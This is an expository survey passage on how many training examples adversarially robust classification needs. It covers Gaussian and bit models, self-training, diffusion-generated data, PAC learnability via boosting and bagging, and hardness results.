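Even when a robust classifier exists, the training examples may be too few to identify it. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, suspected that this was the problem on CIFAR-10. Their adversarially trained network labelled almost all of its training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of test images. Without an attack, it labelled about 87% of test images correctly, so it was mainly the robustness that failed to carry over to new images. They therefore compared how many examples standard and robust learning need on distributions simple enough to analyse.

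### Why one example can be enough for standard accuracy

In the main model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is Gaussian with mean yθ and standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The class centres are θ and −θ, and the learner is not given θ. The length of θ is √D, so its coordinates are typically about 1 in size. The noise level σ is a small constant times D^(1/4). For D = 3,072, D^(1/4) is about 7.4, and σ = 5 is a suitable example.

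A learner with one training example can multiply the input by its label, which gives θ plus noise, and use the result as the weights of a linear classifier. On a new input from class +1, θ contributes about 3,072 to the score. The noise in the weights and in the new input adds a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1,440, so the score has the wrong sign 1.6% of the time.

However, each weight is mostly noise, and an ℓ∞ adversary can exploit a large weight whether or not it is informative. At ε = 1/4, the adversary can lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or about 3,125. This is slightly more than θ contributes to the score, so the robust error is about 51%. If the weights were θ, the adversary could lower the score by only about 610, and the robust error would be far below one in a billion.

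Averaging several examples reduces the noise in the weights. The last column of the table gives the lowest average robust error any learner can achieve if the coordinates of θ are independent and standard normal. This error follows from the earlier formula for two Gaussian classes.

| Training examples (D = 3,072, σ = 5, ε = 1/4) | Standard error, averaging | Robust error, averaging | Robust error, best possible learner |
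|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 51% | 27% |
| 2 | 0.15% | 21% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.02% | 8% | 4% |
| 5 | under 0.001% | 1.1% | 0.5% |

### The lower bound and its proof

Schmidt and colleagues proved that if the coordinates of θ are independent standard normal numbers, every learner has an expected robust error of at least ½(1 − 1/D) whenever

n ≤ ε²σ²/(8 ln D).

Since σ is a constant times D^(1/4), the right-hand side is a constant times ε²√D/log D. With this few examples, no learner does noticeably better than a classifier that always gives the same answer, which has a robust error of one half. For radii up to 1/4, averaging a constant times ε²√D examples is enough for a robust error of 1%. The two bounds differ only by constants and a factor of log D.

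The proof looks at what the learner can know about θ after n examples:

1. Given the examples, θ follows a Gaussian distribution around a best guess m. The guess is the average of the examples, each multiplied by its label, shrunk towards zero. Its coordinates have a typical size of √(n/(σ² + n)), which is small when n is far below σ².
2. As far as the learner can tell, new inputs from class +1 are Gaussian around m, and those from class −1 are Gaussian around −m with the same spread.
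3. The largest coordinate of m is only about √(2 ln D) times the typical one. If it is no larger than ε, the adversary can subtract m from every input of class +1 and add m to every input of class −1.
4. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred at zero, so any classifier is wrong half the time on average.

This adversary uses one perturbation per class and needs to know only the training data, so the same attack works against every classifier a learner could produce from that data.

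### What the constants hide

For D = 3,072, σ = 5 and ε = 1/4, the lower bound applies only when n is at most 0.024, so it does not rule out learning from a single example. The factor of √D, about 55, therefore does not show that robust learning needs 55 times as many examples here. The published upper bound of 64ε²√D examples, or about 222, is also loose, and it assumes that σ is at most 0.23. In the table, five examples are enough for a robust error of about 1%.

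The gap grows slowly with dimension. If D is 100 million and σ keeps the same ratio to D^(1/4), training on one example still gives a standard error of about 1.3%. Reaching a robust error of 1% takes about 220 examples with averaging and about 80 with the best possible learner.

### Bits instead of Gaussians

Schmidt and colleagues also studied a model in which every input coordinate is +1 or −1. Coordinate i equals yθᵢ with probability ½ + τ and −yθᵢ otherwise, where θᵢ is also +1 or −1. Nakkiran's rounding example has this form. If τ is a large enough constant times D^(−1/4), one training example is again enough for a standard error of at most 1%. For D = 3,072, their bound requires τ to be about 0.17, so each coordinate equals yθᵢ about 67% of the time.

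Linear classifiers need many more examples to be robust in this model. For ε below 3τ, they need at least a constant times ε²D/log D examples, which is about √D/log D when ε is close to τ. Above 3τ, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least one sixth, even with unlimited data. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate can be robust at any radius below 1 after a single example. In the Gaussian model, using a nonlinear classifier can't remove the need for extra data, because the lower bound there covers nonlinear classifiers too. Two distributions that are equally easy for standard learning can therefore require very different amounts of data for robust learning.

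### Experiments with smaller training sets

To look for the same gap in images, Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. For each subset size and attack radius, they kept the best result across several network sizes and training radii. On all three datasets, networks needed many more images to reach a given accuracy under attack than without one. The gap was clearest on SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, because standard accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did.

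MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, much as in the bit model, so rounding them should help. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with a fixed thresholding layer, and the network needed far fewer images to become robust. At radius 0.1, this layer made even an ordinarily trained network almost as robust as the best networks of the time. On CIFAR-10, it made no significant difference.

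These experiments measure how much data particular networks need. The MNIST result shows that a small design change can reduce that amount, so the experiments are not evidence of a limit on every learner.

### Do the assumptions fit real data?

The Gaussian gap requires a task that is very easy without an adversary. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, restated the model with more noise, so that standard learning needs n₀ examples instead of one. Robust learning then needs roughly

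n₀ · ε²√(D/n₀),

up to constants and a logarithm. This is more than n₀ only if n₀ is below ε⁴D. For D = 3,072 and ε = 1/4, ε⁴D is 12, and it is still only 192 at ε = 1/2, the upper limit of their range. Nobody learns to classify CIFAR-10 accurately from a few hundred photographs, so for a task that hard the model predicts no gap at all.

The noise also must not be too small. With σ at most D^(1/4)/32, one example is enough for robust learning at any radius up to D^(−1/4)/4, which is 0.034 for D = 3,072. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledged that real images may have much less noise than their theorem assumes. The radius is measured on the model's scale, where the typical coordinate of a class centre is 1, so an ε of 1/4 is a quarter of that size, not a quarter of a pixel's range.

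The theorem also assumes that the learner has no prior information about the direction of θ. Its bound is an average over all directions, so a learner could do better on the directions that occur in practice and worse on others. Schmidt and colleagues noted that convolutional networks already build in some prior information of this kind by applying the same small filters across an image, and they suggested that building in more could help.

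Finally, the noise is independent across coordinates and equally strong in each, which is not true of photographs. *It Is All About Data* criticizes the field more broadly, finding that most theorems on data and robustness assume simple artificial distributions.

### Gaussians of any shape

Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, removed several of these assumptions. They allowed any covariance, any distance between the classes and any convex, symmetric set of perturbations. Suppose that the adversary moves the two class centres as close together as it can, and let r be the distance that remains, measured in standard deviations. The lowest possible robust error is Φ(−r/2). For the best learner, the expected excess over this minimum is, up to smaller factors, at most

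e^(−r²/8) · D/n

in the hardest case, and no learner can guarantee less. The same formula holds without an adversary if r is the full distance between the centres. Both kinds of learning therefore need a number of examples proportional to D, and the adversary changes only the exponential factor.

Under the ℓ2 norm, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and centres at distance m from the origin, the adversary multiplies the excess error by exp(εm − ε²/2). For m = 2 and ε = 1 this is 4.5, and for m = 4 and ε = 2 it is about 400. If m and ε both grow like √D, the ratio is exponential in D. The excess error can still be small when the ratio is large. In the second example, the factor in front of D/n is only 0.14 with the adversary, and the ratio is large because the factor without one is 0.0003. The formula describes large samples, with n well above D, so it does not conflict with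 learning from a few examples when there is little noise.

Dan and colleagues also found that, as n grows, the averaging classifier approaches the classifier with the lowest standard error, which may not have the lowest robust error. Their method estimates the class centres and the covariance, works out how the adversary would shift the centres, and builds a linear classifier for the shifted classes. In a simulation with 50 dimensions and up to 12,800 examples, the excess error of averaging levelled off above zero, while that of their method kept falling.

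### Classes with a gap between them

Gaussian classes always overlap a little, so no classifier can separate them perfectly. In *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021) asked whether robust learning still needs more data when some linear classifier has zero robust error. They found that the answer depends on how much margin the classes leave beyond the perturbation radius.

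If the classes may be only just far enough apart for a robust linear classifier to exist, then for every learner of linear classifiers there is a distribution on which its expected robust error is at least a constant times D/n, where D is the dimension and n is the number of training examples. This holds even if the data's width must be a fixed multiple of the margin, the distance from the data to the best flat boundary. On such data, the standard method of choosing the boundary with the widest margin has an ordinary (non-robust) error of at most a constant times 1/n, whatever the dimension. The bounds differ because a slightly tilted boundary can still separate the classes, but a robust one must be almost exactly right in all D dimensions. Only examples near the margin reveal the correct tilt.

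If the classes leave an extra margin γ beyond the radius, the dependence on D disappears. One of their algorithms then achieves a robust error of at most a constant times Δ²/(γ²n), where Δ is the diameter of the data. For data 20 times as wide as the extra margin, this is a constant times 400/n. The relevant quantity in a linear problem is therefore the margin left after subtracting ε, not the dimension. The result applies directly to photographs only if a flat boundary separates their classes, though Bhattacharjee and colleagues extended the upper bound to kernel methods, which draw flat boundaries after transforming the data.

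### When more data widens a gap

A robust classifier can also have a higher error on unperturbed data than an ordinary one, and more data does not always fix this. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) measured the difference in test loss between a robustly trained linear model and an ordinary one on unperturbed Gaussian data, using a loss that falls linearly as the score for the correct label rises.

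Suppose every coordinate of the class mean is μ₀ and the noise has standard deviation σ₀. If ε is below μ₀, the difference first grows with the number of training examples n, then shrinks to zero. For σ₀ = 5μ₀ and ε = μ₀/4, it grows at least until n reaches 37. If ε is above μ₀, the difference keeps growing towards a fixed limit. This happens because the robust learner ignores any coordinate whose average in the training data is smaller than ε. When n is small, noise pushes some averages above ε, but as n grows they all approach μ₀, which is below ε, so the learner ignores every coordinate.

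This second case is less alarming because every classifier has a robust error of at least 50% against an adversary this strong. If the adversary can erase only some coordinates, the robust model permanently gives up information that the ordinary model uses, as in the example of Tsipras and colleagues. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) similarly found that no classifier minimizes both standard and robust error when Gaussian classes have unequal frequencies.

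### Extra images without extra labels

The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues applies to the number of labelled examples, but the additional examples do not need labels. Carmon and colleagues used self-training to prove this for the same Gaussian model. The learner first builds an ordinary classifier from n₀ labelled examples, then uses it to label a larger unlabelled set and averages the results as before. With 288 · n₀ · ε²√(D/n₀) unlabelled examples, the robust error is at most 0.1%. The corresponding bound for labelled data has a constant of 4 instead of 288.

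Self-training works because the guessed labels only have to be right more often than wrong. If a third of them are wrong, the wrong third cancels half of the correct two thirds, and the average points towards θ but has a third of its length. This length does not affect a linear classifier's predictions, and the noise shrinks as the unlabelled set grows. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) independently proved that a single labelled example can be enough, and *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) reached a similar conclusion for a Gaussian mixture.

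Unlabelled examples that carry no signal make the method less efficient. If only half of the examples are relevant, Carmon and colleagues' analysis requires twice as many relevant ones as it would if all were relevant, and so four times as many examples in total.

They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was made. At ℓ∞ radius 8/255, robust accuracy rose from 55.4% for the best comparable network to 62.5%, and standard accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. A network trained on the same pictures without an adversary had a robust accuracy of zero. Training with the extra pictures and only 8,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels gave better robustness than training with all the labels and no extra pictures. That comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because a classifier trained to recognize the CIFAR-10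 classes had selected the pictures.

SVHN gives a cleaner test, since its extra images come with labels that a researcher can hide. Under attack at radius 4/255, the accuracies were:

| SVHN training data | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 73,000 labelled images | 75.3% |
| The same, plus 531,000 images with labels hidden | 86.0% |
| All 604,000 images with labels | 86.4% |

Nearly all of the gain came from the images themselves.

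### Generated images

The creators of Tiny Images withdrew it over offensive content. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) replaced it with images from generators trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. An ordinary classifier labelled the generated images, and a robust network then trained on them and the original images. At radius 8/255, the best robust accuracy without outside data rose from 57.1% to 66.1%, slightly above the 65.9% that an earlier network had reached with extra real images. The best generator was a diffusion model. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) had reached 63.6% with a diffusion model.

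Gowal and colleagues found that even very poor images helped a little. They fitted a Gaussian distribution to each class, drew 100,000 blurry samples from it, and mixed in one generated image for every four real ones. This raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points. They argue that a large enough network can benefit from unrealistic images if the classifier that labels them is accurate, the generator rarely makes images that fool it, and every realistic image has some chance of appearing.

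Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, reached 70.7% with a newer diffusion model and no outside data. Training a generator on 50,000 labelled images and then training a classifier on the generator's output is still a way of learning from those 50,000 images, so any theorem about every learner covers it. The rise from 57% to 71% therefore shows that the earlier networks had not reached the limit set by the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. The differences were the computation and the assumptions about images built into the generator, which are the kind of prior knowledge that Schmidt and colleagues had named as a way around their bound.

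Training on generated images also improves proven robustness. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) reported gains of up to 5.28 points on CIFAR-10. The difference between training and test accuracy mostly disappeared, whether the networks trained on 1, 5 or 10 million extra images, so overfitting cannot explain most of the remaining error.

Diffusion models were still central to robust training in 2026. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) used up to 50 million generated images for CIFAR-10 and also trained the classifier to match the diffusion model's internal features. This improved standard and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), earlier work on scaling found that robust accuracy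 on CIFAR-10 rises with network size and with the amount and quality of generated data, but levels off near 90%, partly because some attacked images also fool people.

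## Samples needed when the distribution can be anything

In the Gaussian model, the learner knows the shape of the distribution and lacks only the class centres. The usual framework for guarantees that hold for every distribution is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A learner receives n examples from an unknown distribution and succeeds if the error of its classifier is at most η above that of the best classifier in a fixed class, such as all networks of a certain design. The sample complexity is the number of examples the learner needs to succeed with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the distribution.

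Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, asked which classes are learnable when error means robust error. They used the corrupted-instance definition, so the learner has to give every allowed perturbation of an input the original input's label. The allowed perturbations can form any set, such as a ball of radius ε. The realizable case assumes that some classifier in the class has zero robust error, and the agnostic case drops this assumption.

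### VC dimension and its dual

The VC dimension d of a class is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, threshold classifiers cut a line at some position and label the points above the cut positive and the rest negative. They can give a single point either label, but they can't make the lower of two points positive and the higher one negative, so d = 1. For linear classifiers in D dimensions, d = D + 1.

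Ordinary PAC learning needs a number of examples proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/η in the realizable case, and to (d + log(1/δ))/η² in the agnostic case. A learner can come close to these numbers by choosing any classifier in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the training set. Such a learner is proper, meaning it always outputs a member of the class. An improper learner may output something else, such as a majority vote of several members.

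The dual VC dimension d* swaps the roles of inputs and classifiers. Each input splits the classifiers into those that label it positive and those that don't, and d* is the size of the largest set of classifiers that inputs can split in every possible way. For linear classifiers, d* is about the same as d. The largest possible d* for a given d is 2^(d+1) − 1, which is 2,047 when d = 10.

### A class that no proper learner can learn robustly

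Montasser and colleagues found a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can robustly learn, however many examples it has. For a learner with n examples, the construction starts with 3n points whose ε-balls do not overlap. Each classifier in the class is vulnerable at n of these points because it outputs −1 at one spot within ε of each. It outputs +1 everywhere else. The class contains one classifier for every choice of n vulnerable points, and no two classifiers output −1 at the same spot.

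Every classifier in the class gives the same label to two spots of the same classifier, and none gives −1 to two spots of different classifiers. The class therefore cannot label any two inputs in all four ways, so its VC dimension is 1.

Suppose the data is spread evenly over 2n of the 3n points, all labeled +1. One classifier is vulnerable only at the n unused points, so its robust error is zero. A proper learner with n examples leaves at least 2n points unseen. At least half of those are in use, but the learner cannot tell which. It must pick a classifier with n vulnerable points, and its best choice is to place them all among the unseen points, where on average at least half of them will be in use. Its expected robust error is therefore at least one quarter. Montasser and colleagues combined one copy of this construction for every n into a single class, so no sample size is enough for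 a proper learner to learn that class robustly.

An improper learner can solve this task without any data by answering +1 everywhere. No member of the class does this, because every member has vulnerable points.

Isolated spots like these are artificial, and Montasser and colleagues left open whether classes of neural networks behave in the same way. On a computer, each input also has a finite number k of perturbations, so the impossibility no longer applies. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour proved that choosing the classifier with the fewest robust mistakes then works with roughly d · log k/η examples. Montasser and colleagues showed that proper learners sometimes cannot avoid a factor of log k. For a CIFAR-10 image at ℓ∞ radius 8, k can be as large as 17^3072, whose natural logarithm is about 8,700.

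### Uniform convergence and Rademacher complexity

Earlier guarantees for adversarial training relied on uniform convergence, which means that with enough examples, every classifier in the class has nearly the same robust error on the training set as on new data. One way to prove uniform convergence is to bound the adversarial Rademacher complexity of the class. This complexity measures how closely the robust losses of some classifier in the class can follow random signs assigned to the training examples, so a low value means that the class cannot fit noise.

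As in the Gaussian model, how much an ℓ∞ adversary can harm a linear classifier depends on the sum of the absolute weights. If the weights have ℓ2 length at most 1, this sum can be as large as √D, and the adversary raises the complexity of the scores by at most about 0.4 · ε√D/√n. If the sum is at most 1, the increase is at most about 0.4 · ε/√n in any dimension. In the class with isolated spots, robust mistakes can follow any pattern of signs at every sample size, so uniform convergence fails, although an improper learner succeeds.

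### The improper learner of 2019

Montasser and colleagues also proved that an improper learner can robustly learn every class with a finite VC dimension. Their method relies on a robust minimizer, a procedure that returns a member of the class with the fewest robust mistakes on a given set of examples. Adversarial training approximates this procedure.

The method first adds every allowed perturbation of every training example to the training set. It then keeps one representative of each group of perturbations that the candidate classifiers treat alike, which leaves a finite set. Finally, it uses boosting, which trains classifiers in turn and concentrates on the inputs that earlier ones got wrong, to produce a majority vote that is right on the whole set. The vote depends on only about d · d* of the original examples. A classifier that is determined by so few examples and is right on all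 the others is unlikely to do badly on new data.

In the realizable case, this takes about d · d*/η examples, up to logarithms. Because d* can be exponential in d, the bound can be too. For d = 10, the factor d · d* can exceed 20,000, while the corresponding factor for ordinary learning is 10. For seven years, nobody knew whether any classes need that many examples.

### Linear sample complexity in 2026

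In August 2026, Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proved that a number of examples proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/η is enough in the realizable case, for every class and every set of perturbations. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently proved the same result in September. They also proved that a number proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/η² is enough in the agnostic case, where Montasser's bound has extra logarithmic factors. Both papers acknowledge that language models helped to develop the proofs.

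These rates match ordinary PAC learning up to constants. No learner can improve on them for every set of perturbations, because ordinary learning is the case in which the adversary can change nothing. A single formula covers both cases. If the best classifier in the class has robust error R, the learner's robust error is at most

R + C · (√(R(d + log(1/δ))/n) + (d + log(1/δ))/n),

where C is a constant.

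Both methods use bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996. Bagging trains many classifiers on random parts of the training set and combines their predictions by vote. In Montasser's version, each part is sampled with replacement from an initial stretch of the data. Hanneke and Shaeiri's version, binomial bagging, uses every subset of the training set.

Voting helps because different robust minimizers can be vulnerable to different perturbations. To defeat the vote, an adversary has to find one perturbation that fools at least half of them. Any one minimizer may be fooled by some perturbation of almost every input, but Montasser showed that for most inputs, no single perturbation fools more than a small share of the minimizers trained on random samples.

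| Method (realizable case) | Examples for robust error η | Calls to the robust minimizer |
|---|---|---|
| A single robust minimizer | No finite number for some classes | 1 |
| Boosting (2019) | About d · d*/η, up to logarithms | About n^d |
| Montasser's bagging | About d/η | About d* |
| Binomial bagging, all subsets | About d/η | About 2^n |

Binomial bagging can also select subsets at random, in which case it needs about d* + log n calls for each of the several prefixes of the data it uses.

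### The counting proof

In their proof for the realizable case, Hanneke and Shaeiri take n examples that some classifier in the class labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. They remove one example, train a robust minimizer on every subset of the rest, and let the resulting classifiers vote on the perturbations of the removed example. They repeat this for each example and prove that the vote makes a robust mistake on at most 60d of the examples, whatever n is.

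1. **Fix one perturbation per mistake.** For each of the q examples, choose a perturbation zᵢ that the vote gets wrong. The rest of the proof uses only these q points, so the number of other perturbations doesn't matter.
2. **Many subsets make many mistakes.** If the vote is wrong at zᵢ, at least half of the subsets without example i produce a classifier that is wrong there. These make up at least a quarter of all 2^n subsets. On average, then, a subset's classifier is wrong at q/4 or more of the q points. Since none can be wrong at more than q, at least one sixteenth of the subsets must produce classifiers that are wrong at q/5 points or more.
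3. **There are few patterns of mistakes.** Record which of the q points a classifier gets wrong. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class of VC dimension d can produce at most (eq/d)^d such patterns when q is at least d. At least one pattern with q/5 or more mistakes must therefore come from a share of at least 1/(16(eq/d)^d) of all subsets.
4. **Each mistake reveals a missing example.** If a subset contains example i, its robust minimizer is right on every perturbation of that example, including zᵢ. Every subset that produces the pattern must therefore omit all the examples that the pattern marks as mistakes. There are at least q/5 of these, and at most a share 2^(−q/5) of all subsets omit them all.
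5. **Compare the two shares.** Steps 3 and 4 together require 2^(q/5) ≤ 16(eq/d)^d. The left side grows much faster with q, and the inequality fails from q = 60d onward. For d = 1 and q = 60, for example, the left side is 4,096 and the right side about 2,600.

A new example is statistically no different from one removed at random, so a vote trained on n examples has an expected robust error of at most 60d/(n + 1). To show that the error is low with high probability, and not only on average, Hanneke and Shaeiri combined votes trained on many initial segments of the data. In the agnostic case, robust minimizers can be wrong even on their training examples, and a simple majority vote is too crude. The learner instead records the share of classifiers that vote for each label and uses separate data to choose the threshold at which its answer changes.

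The argument fails for a single robust minimizer because the adversary can choose a different perturbation for each classifier. Step 3 requires the same points for all the classifiers, and the vote provides them.

### The number of calls depends on the dual dimension

Montasser's method needs about d* classifiers because a random selection has to approximate the full vote at every input at once. Without an adversary, a majority vote of three classifiers gives an optimal learner. Montasser proved that robust learning has no such shortcut if the learner can get classifiers only by calling the robust minimizer.

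For every d and every sample size, there are classes with VC dimension d and d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which a learner needs at least d* calls. If it makes fewer, then for one of these classes and some distribution, its robust error exceeds 20% with probability at least one third, even though the class contains a classifier with zero robust error. For d = 10, a learner may therefore need 2,047 calls, however much data it has.

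In the construction, the class is so large that many wrong candidates remain consistent with the training set, and the minimizer is very unlikely to return the right one. Suppose it has returned fewer than d* classifiers, and split them into two groups of nearly equal size. The construction contains an input u with true label +1 and an input v with true label −1 such that the first group labels both inputs −1 and the second labels both +1. No combination of the returned classifiers can tell u from v, so the learner has to guess. The adversary can turn a positive example into u and a negative one into v, and the learner is wrong about half the time.

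This proof uses extreme classes. For linear classifiers, d* is about d, so the number of calls grows only in proportion to d. The proof also assumes that the learner does not know the class, whereas someone who trains a network knows its design and may have other ways to use it. The number of calls does not measure how long each one takes to compute.

### Why the Gaussian gap remains

The √D gap that Schmidt and colleagues proved is compatible with the 2026 theorems, because those theorems compare worst cases. A distribution that is hard for ordinary learning can have all its probability on d points that the class can label in every possible way, with labels chosen at random. The learner then has to see most of the points even without an adversary, so an adversary can make the task only a little harder.

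In the Gaussian model, ordinary learning takes unusually few samples. For D = 3,072, linear classifiers have a VC dimension of 3,073, so the worst-case figure d/η is about 300,000 for an error of 1%. Yet in the earlier example, one training sample was enough for accuracy and five for robustness. The separated data that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied follow the same pattern. Even when data are easy to classify accurately, robustness may therefore require many more samples.

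An adversary can also make learning easier. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro gave an example in which the class contains every possible classifier and the adversary can turn any input into any other. Ordinary learning is impossible because the VC dimension is infinite. But only a constant classifier can be robust, so in the realizable case one example is enough to find it. The exact number of samples needed for a given class and set of perturbations can therefore be far below d/η, and Hanneke and Shaeiri list finding a simple formula for it as an open problem.

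### What the guarantees assume

The learner must know the set of perturbations, because the robust minimizer uses it. The guarantee does not cover an adversary who makes changes outside that set. Training and test examples must also come from the same distribution, and the 2026 theorems cover classification with two labels.

The minimizer has to be exact because step 4 of the proof requires a classifier trained on an example to be right on all of that example's perturbations. Adversarial training checks only the perturbations that its attack finds, so others can still fool the network. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggested testing whether a vote of adversarially trained networks generalizes better, but neither 2026 paper includes experiments. A failing robust minimizer would overfit, as robust training on CIFAR-10 often does, but the theorems do not show that both kinds of overfitting have the same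 cause.

The hypothesis class must also contain a good robust classifier. If the best one has a robust error of 40%, the theorem guarantees only an error close to 40%. We therefore can't tell from a small sample complexity whether the data classes overlap or whether a network is large enough.

The constant 60 makes the bound 60d/(n + 1) uninformative for CIFAR-10. With 50,000 training images, the bound is below 100% only if d is at most 833, and even linear classifiers on these images have a VC dimension of 3,073. The same proof gives the same weak bound without an adversary, so the theorem is useful for comparing learning with and without an adversary, but not for predicting how many images a network needs.

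Some researchers relax the goal by testing the learner at radius ε but comparing it with the best classifier at a slightly larger radius. Before 2026, the best bound for this easier task grew with the input dimension. Montasser's theorem removes that dependence. Even under this relaxation, fully proper learning can be impossible for a class of VC dimension 1, a result that Hanneke and Shaeiri attribute to Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025).

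### If an attack can change the true label

By contrast, even unlimited data may not be enough under the error-region definition, which compares the classifier's prediction with the true label of the perturbed input. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which inputs are strings of bits and the true label equals either the first bit or the second. The first two bits always agree in the data, so the learner cannot tell from any training set which rule is right, and either rule has zero standard error. But an adversary who flips one of the two bits reaches an input where the rules disagree. Whatever classifier the learner chooses, its robust error is at least 50% under one of the rules.

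Gourdeau and colleagues extended this to almost every class. Unless a class contains only one rule, or two rules that disagree on every input, no learner can learn it robustly for all distributions from a number of examples polynomial in D, 1/η and 1/δ, even if the adversary can flip only one bit. The proof uses two rules and a distribution that rarely produces inputs on which they differ, but often produces inputs one bit flip away from those. A later thesis, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), calls this distribution "badly-behaved, and quite unnatural".

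The difficulty also arises when strings of bits are drawn uniformly at random. Consider monotone conjunctions, the rules that require every bit on a list to be 1. Suppose the true rule is one of two conjunctions, each with its own 40 bits. A random string satisfies a given one with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion, so even a billion examples will almost certainly all be negative. But at least half of all strings have 20 or more of the second rule's bits set to 1. An adversary who can flip 20 bits can make these strings satisfy the second rule while the first still labels them negative. The learner cannot determine from the examples which label is right, so its average robust error over the two possible rules is at least about 25%.

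Gourdeau and colleagues showed that the threshold is roughly log D flips. Below it, a learner can find robust conjunctions from polynomially many examples if the distribution gives neighbouring strings similar probabilities, as the uniform distribution does. No learner can do this when the number of flips is above the threshold.

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning*, used concentration of measure to prove a similar result for continuous data. For Gaussian inputs and an ℓ2 adversary whose perturbations are a vanishing fraction of an input's length, robustly learning a half-space can take a number of examples exponential in D. Ordinary learning takes only polynomially many. The proof has two steps:

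- Two half-spaces can disagree on a tiny share α of inputs. A learner needs about 1/α examples to see one of these inputs, and until then it cannot rule out an error of about α/2.
- Concentration of measure turns even this tiny error into a large robust error.

In the earlier Gaussian example, keeping robust error at 1% required a standard error of about two in a quadrillion. A learner would need hundreds of trillions of examples to guarantee that. Diochnos and colleagues showed that, for some problems, no number of examples is enough if the adversary can also delete a tiny fraction of the training examples.

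The strength of these bounds depends on the adversary's budget. On strings of D random bits, the concentration argument shows that a learner needs at least 2^(cb²/D) examples against an adversary who flips b bits, where c is a constant. This bound is informative only if b is at least about √D, or 100 bits for D = 10,000. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) proves a bound that is exponential in b itself, so it also covers adversaries who flip fewer bits, though for somewhat more restricted classes of rules.

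These examples are consistent with the 2026 theorems, which guarantee only a robust error close to that of the best classifier. Under the corrupted-instance definition, even the best classifier has a high robust error in both. In the two-bit example, an adversary can turn both 00 and 11 into 01, so if the two starting points are equally common, every classifier has a robust error of at least 50%. The half-space example is similar, because almost every input lies within the adversary's reach of the true boundary. Under the error-region definition, the true rule has zero robust error in both examples, but the learner cannot identify it from the training labels.

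If the true label never changes within the perturbation radius, low robust error under the corrupted-instance definition guarantees low robust error under the error-region definition, so the 2026 upper bounds apply to both. Diochnos and colleagues noted that this condition normally holds for images and speech when perturbations are small. One can therefore decide which theorems apply to a dataset by checking whether people would still give the perturbed inputs their original labels.

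If the labels do change, a learner may be able to ask for the labels of inputs it chooses. Gourdeau and colleagues pointed out that this makes monotone conjunctions easy to learn. The learner starts with the string of all ones, which is always positive, and sets one bit at a time to 0. The label changes exactly when that bit is in the conjunction, so the learner can identify the whole rule with D questions, leaving no misclassified inputs for an adversary to reach.

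## When robust classifiers exist but cannot be found efficiently

A learner may have enough examples to identify a robust classifier and still lack the computing time to find it. The bagging theorems leave this possibility open, because they count calls to a robust minimizer and not the time each call takes. Several groups have built classification tasks with four properties:

- A robust classifier exists.
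- A number of examples polynomial in D is enough to identify one.
- A simple, fast algorithm learns a classifier with almost no standard error.
- No algorithm that runs in time polynomial in D learns a robust classifier.

Nobody can yet prove that every efficient algorithm fails to find a robust classifier. If P equals NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, a fast algorithm could search for a robust classifier that fits the examples. Each result therefore restricts the learner or relies on a hardness assumption.

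### Learners that see only averages

Bubeck and colleagues built the first such task in 2018, for learners that use statistical queries. Such a learner chooses a function with values between 0 and 1, such as one that equals 1 when the third coordinate is positive. It then receives the function's average over each class, with an error of up to τ, but never sees individual examples. With real data, a learner can estimate T such averages from roughly T/τ² examples. Logistic regression, support vector machines and stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, fit this model, but nearest-neighbour rules do not.

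The classes in this task differ only in directions that the learner does not know. In a simplified version with one hidden direction, a point from class 0 has coordinate −1 or 1 along it, with equal probability. A point from class 1 has coordinate 0 with probability 2/3, and −√3 or √3 with probability 1/6 each. In every perpendicular direction, both classes are standard Gaussian noise. Anyone who knows the hidden direction can classify every point correctly, even after a perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.36, because the two classes' values along it are at least √3 − 1 ≈ 0.73 apart.

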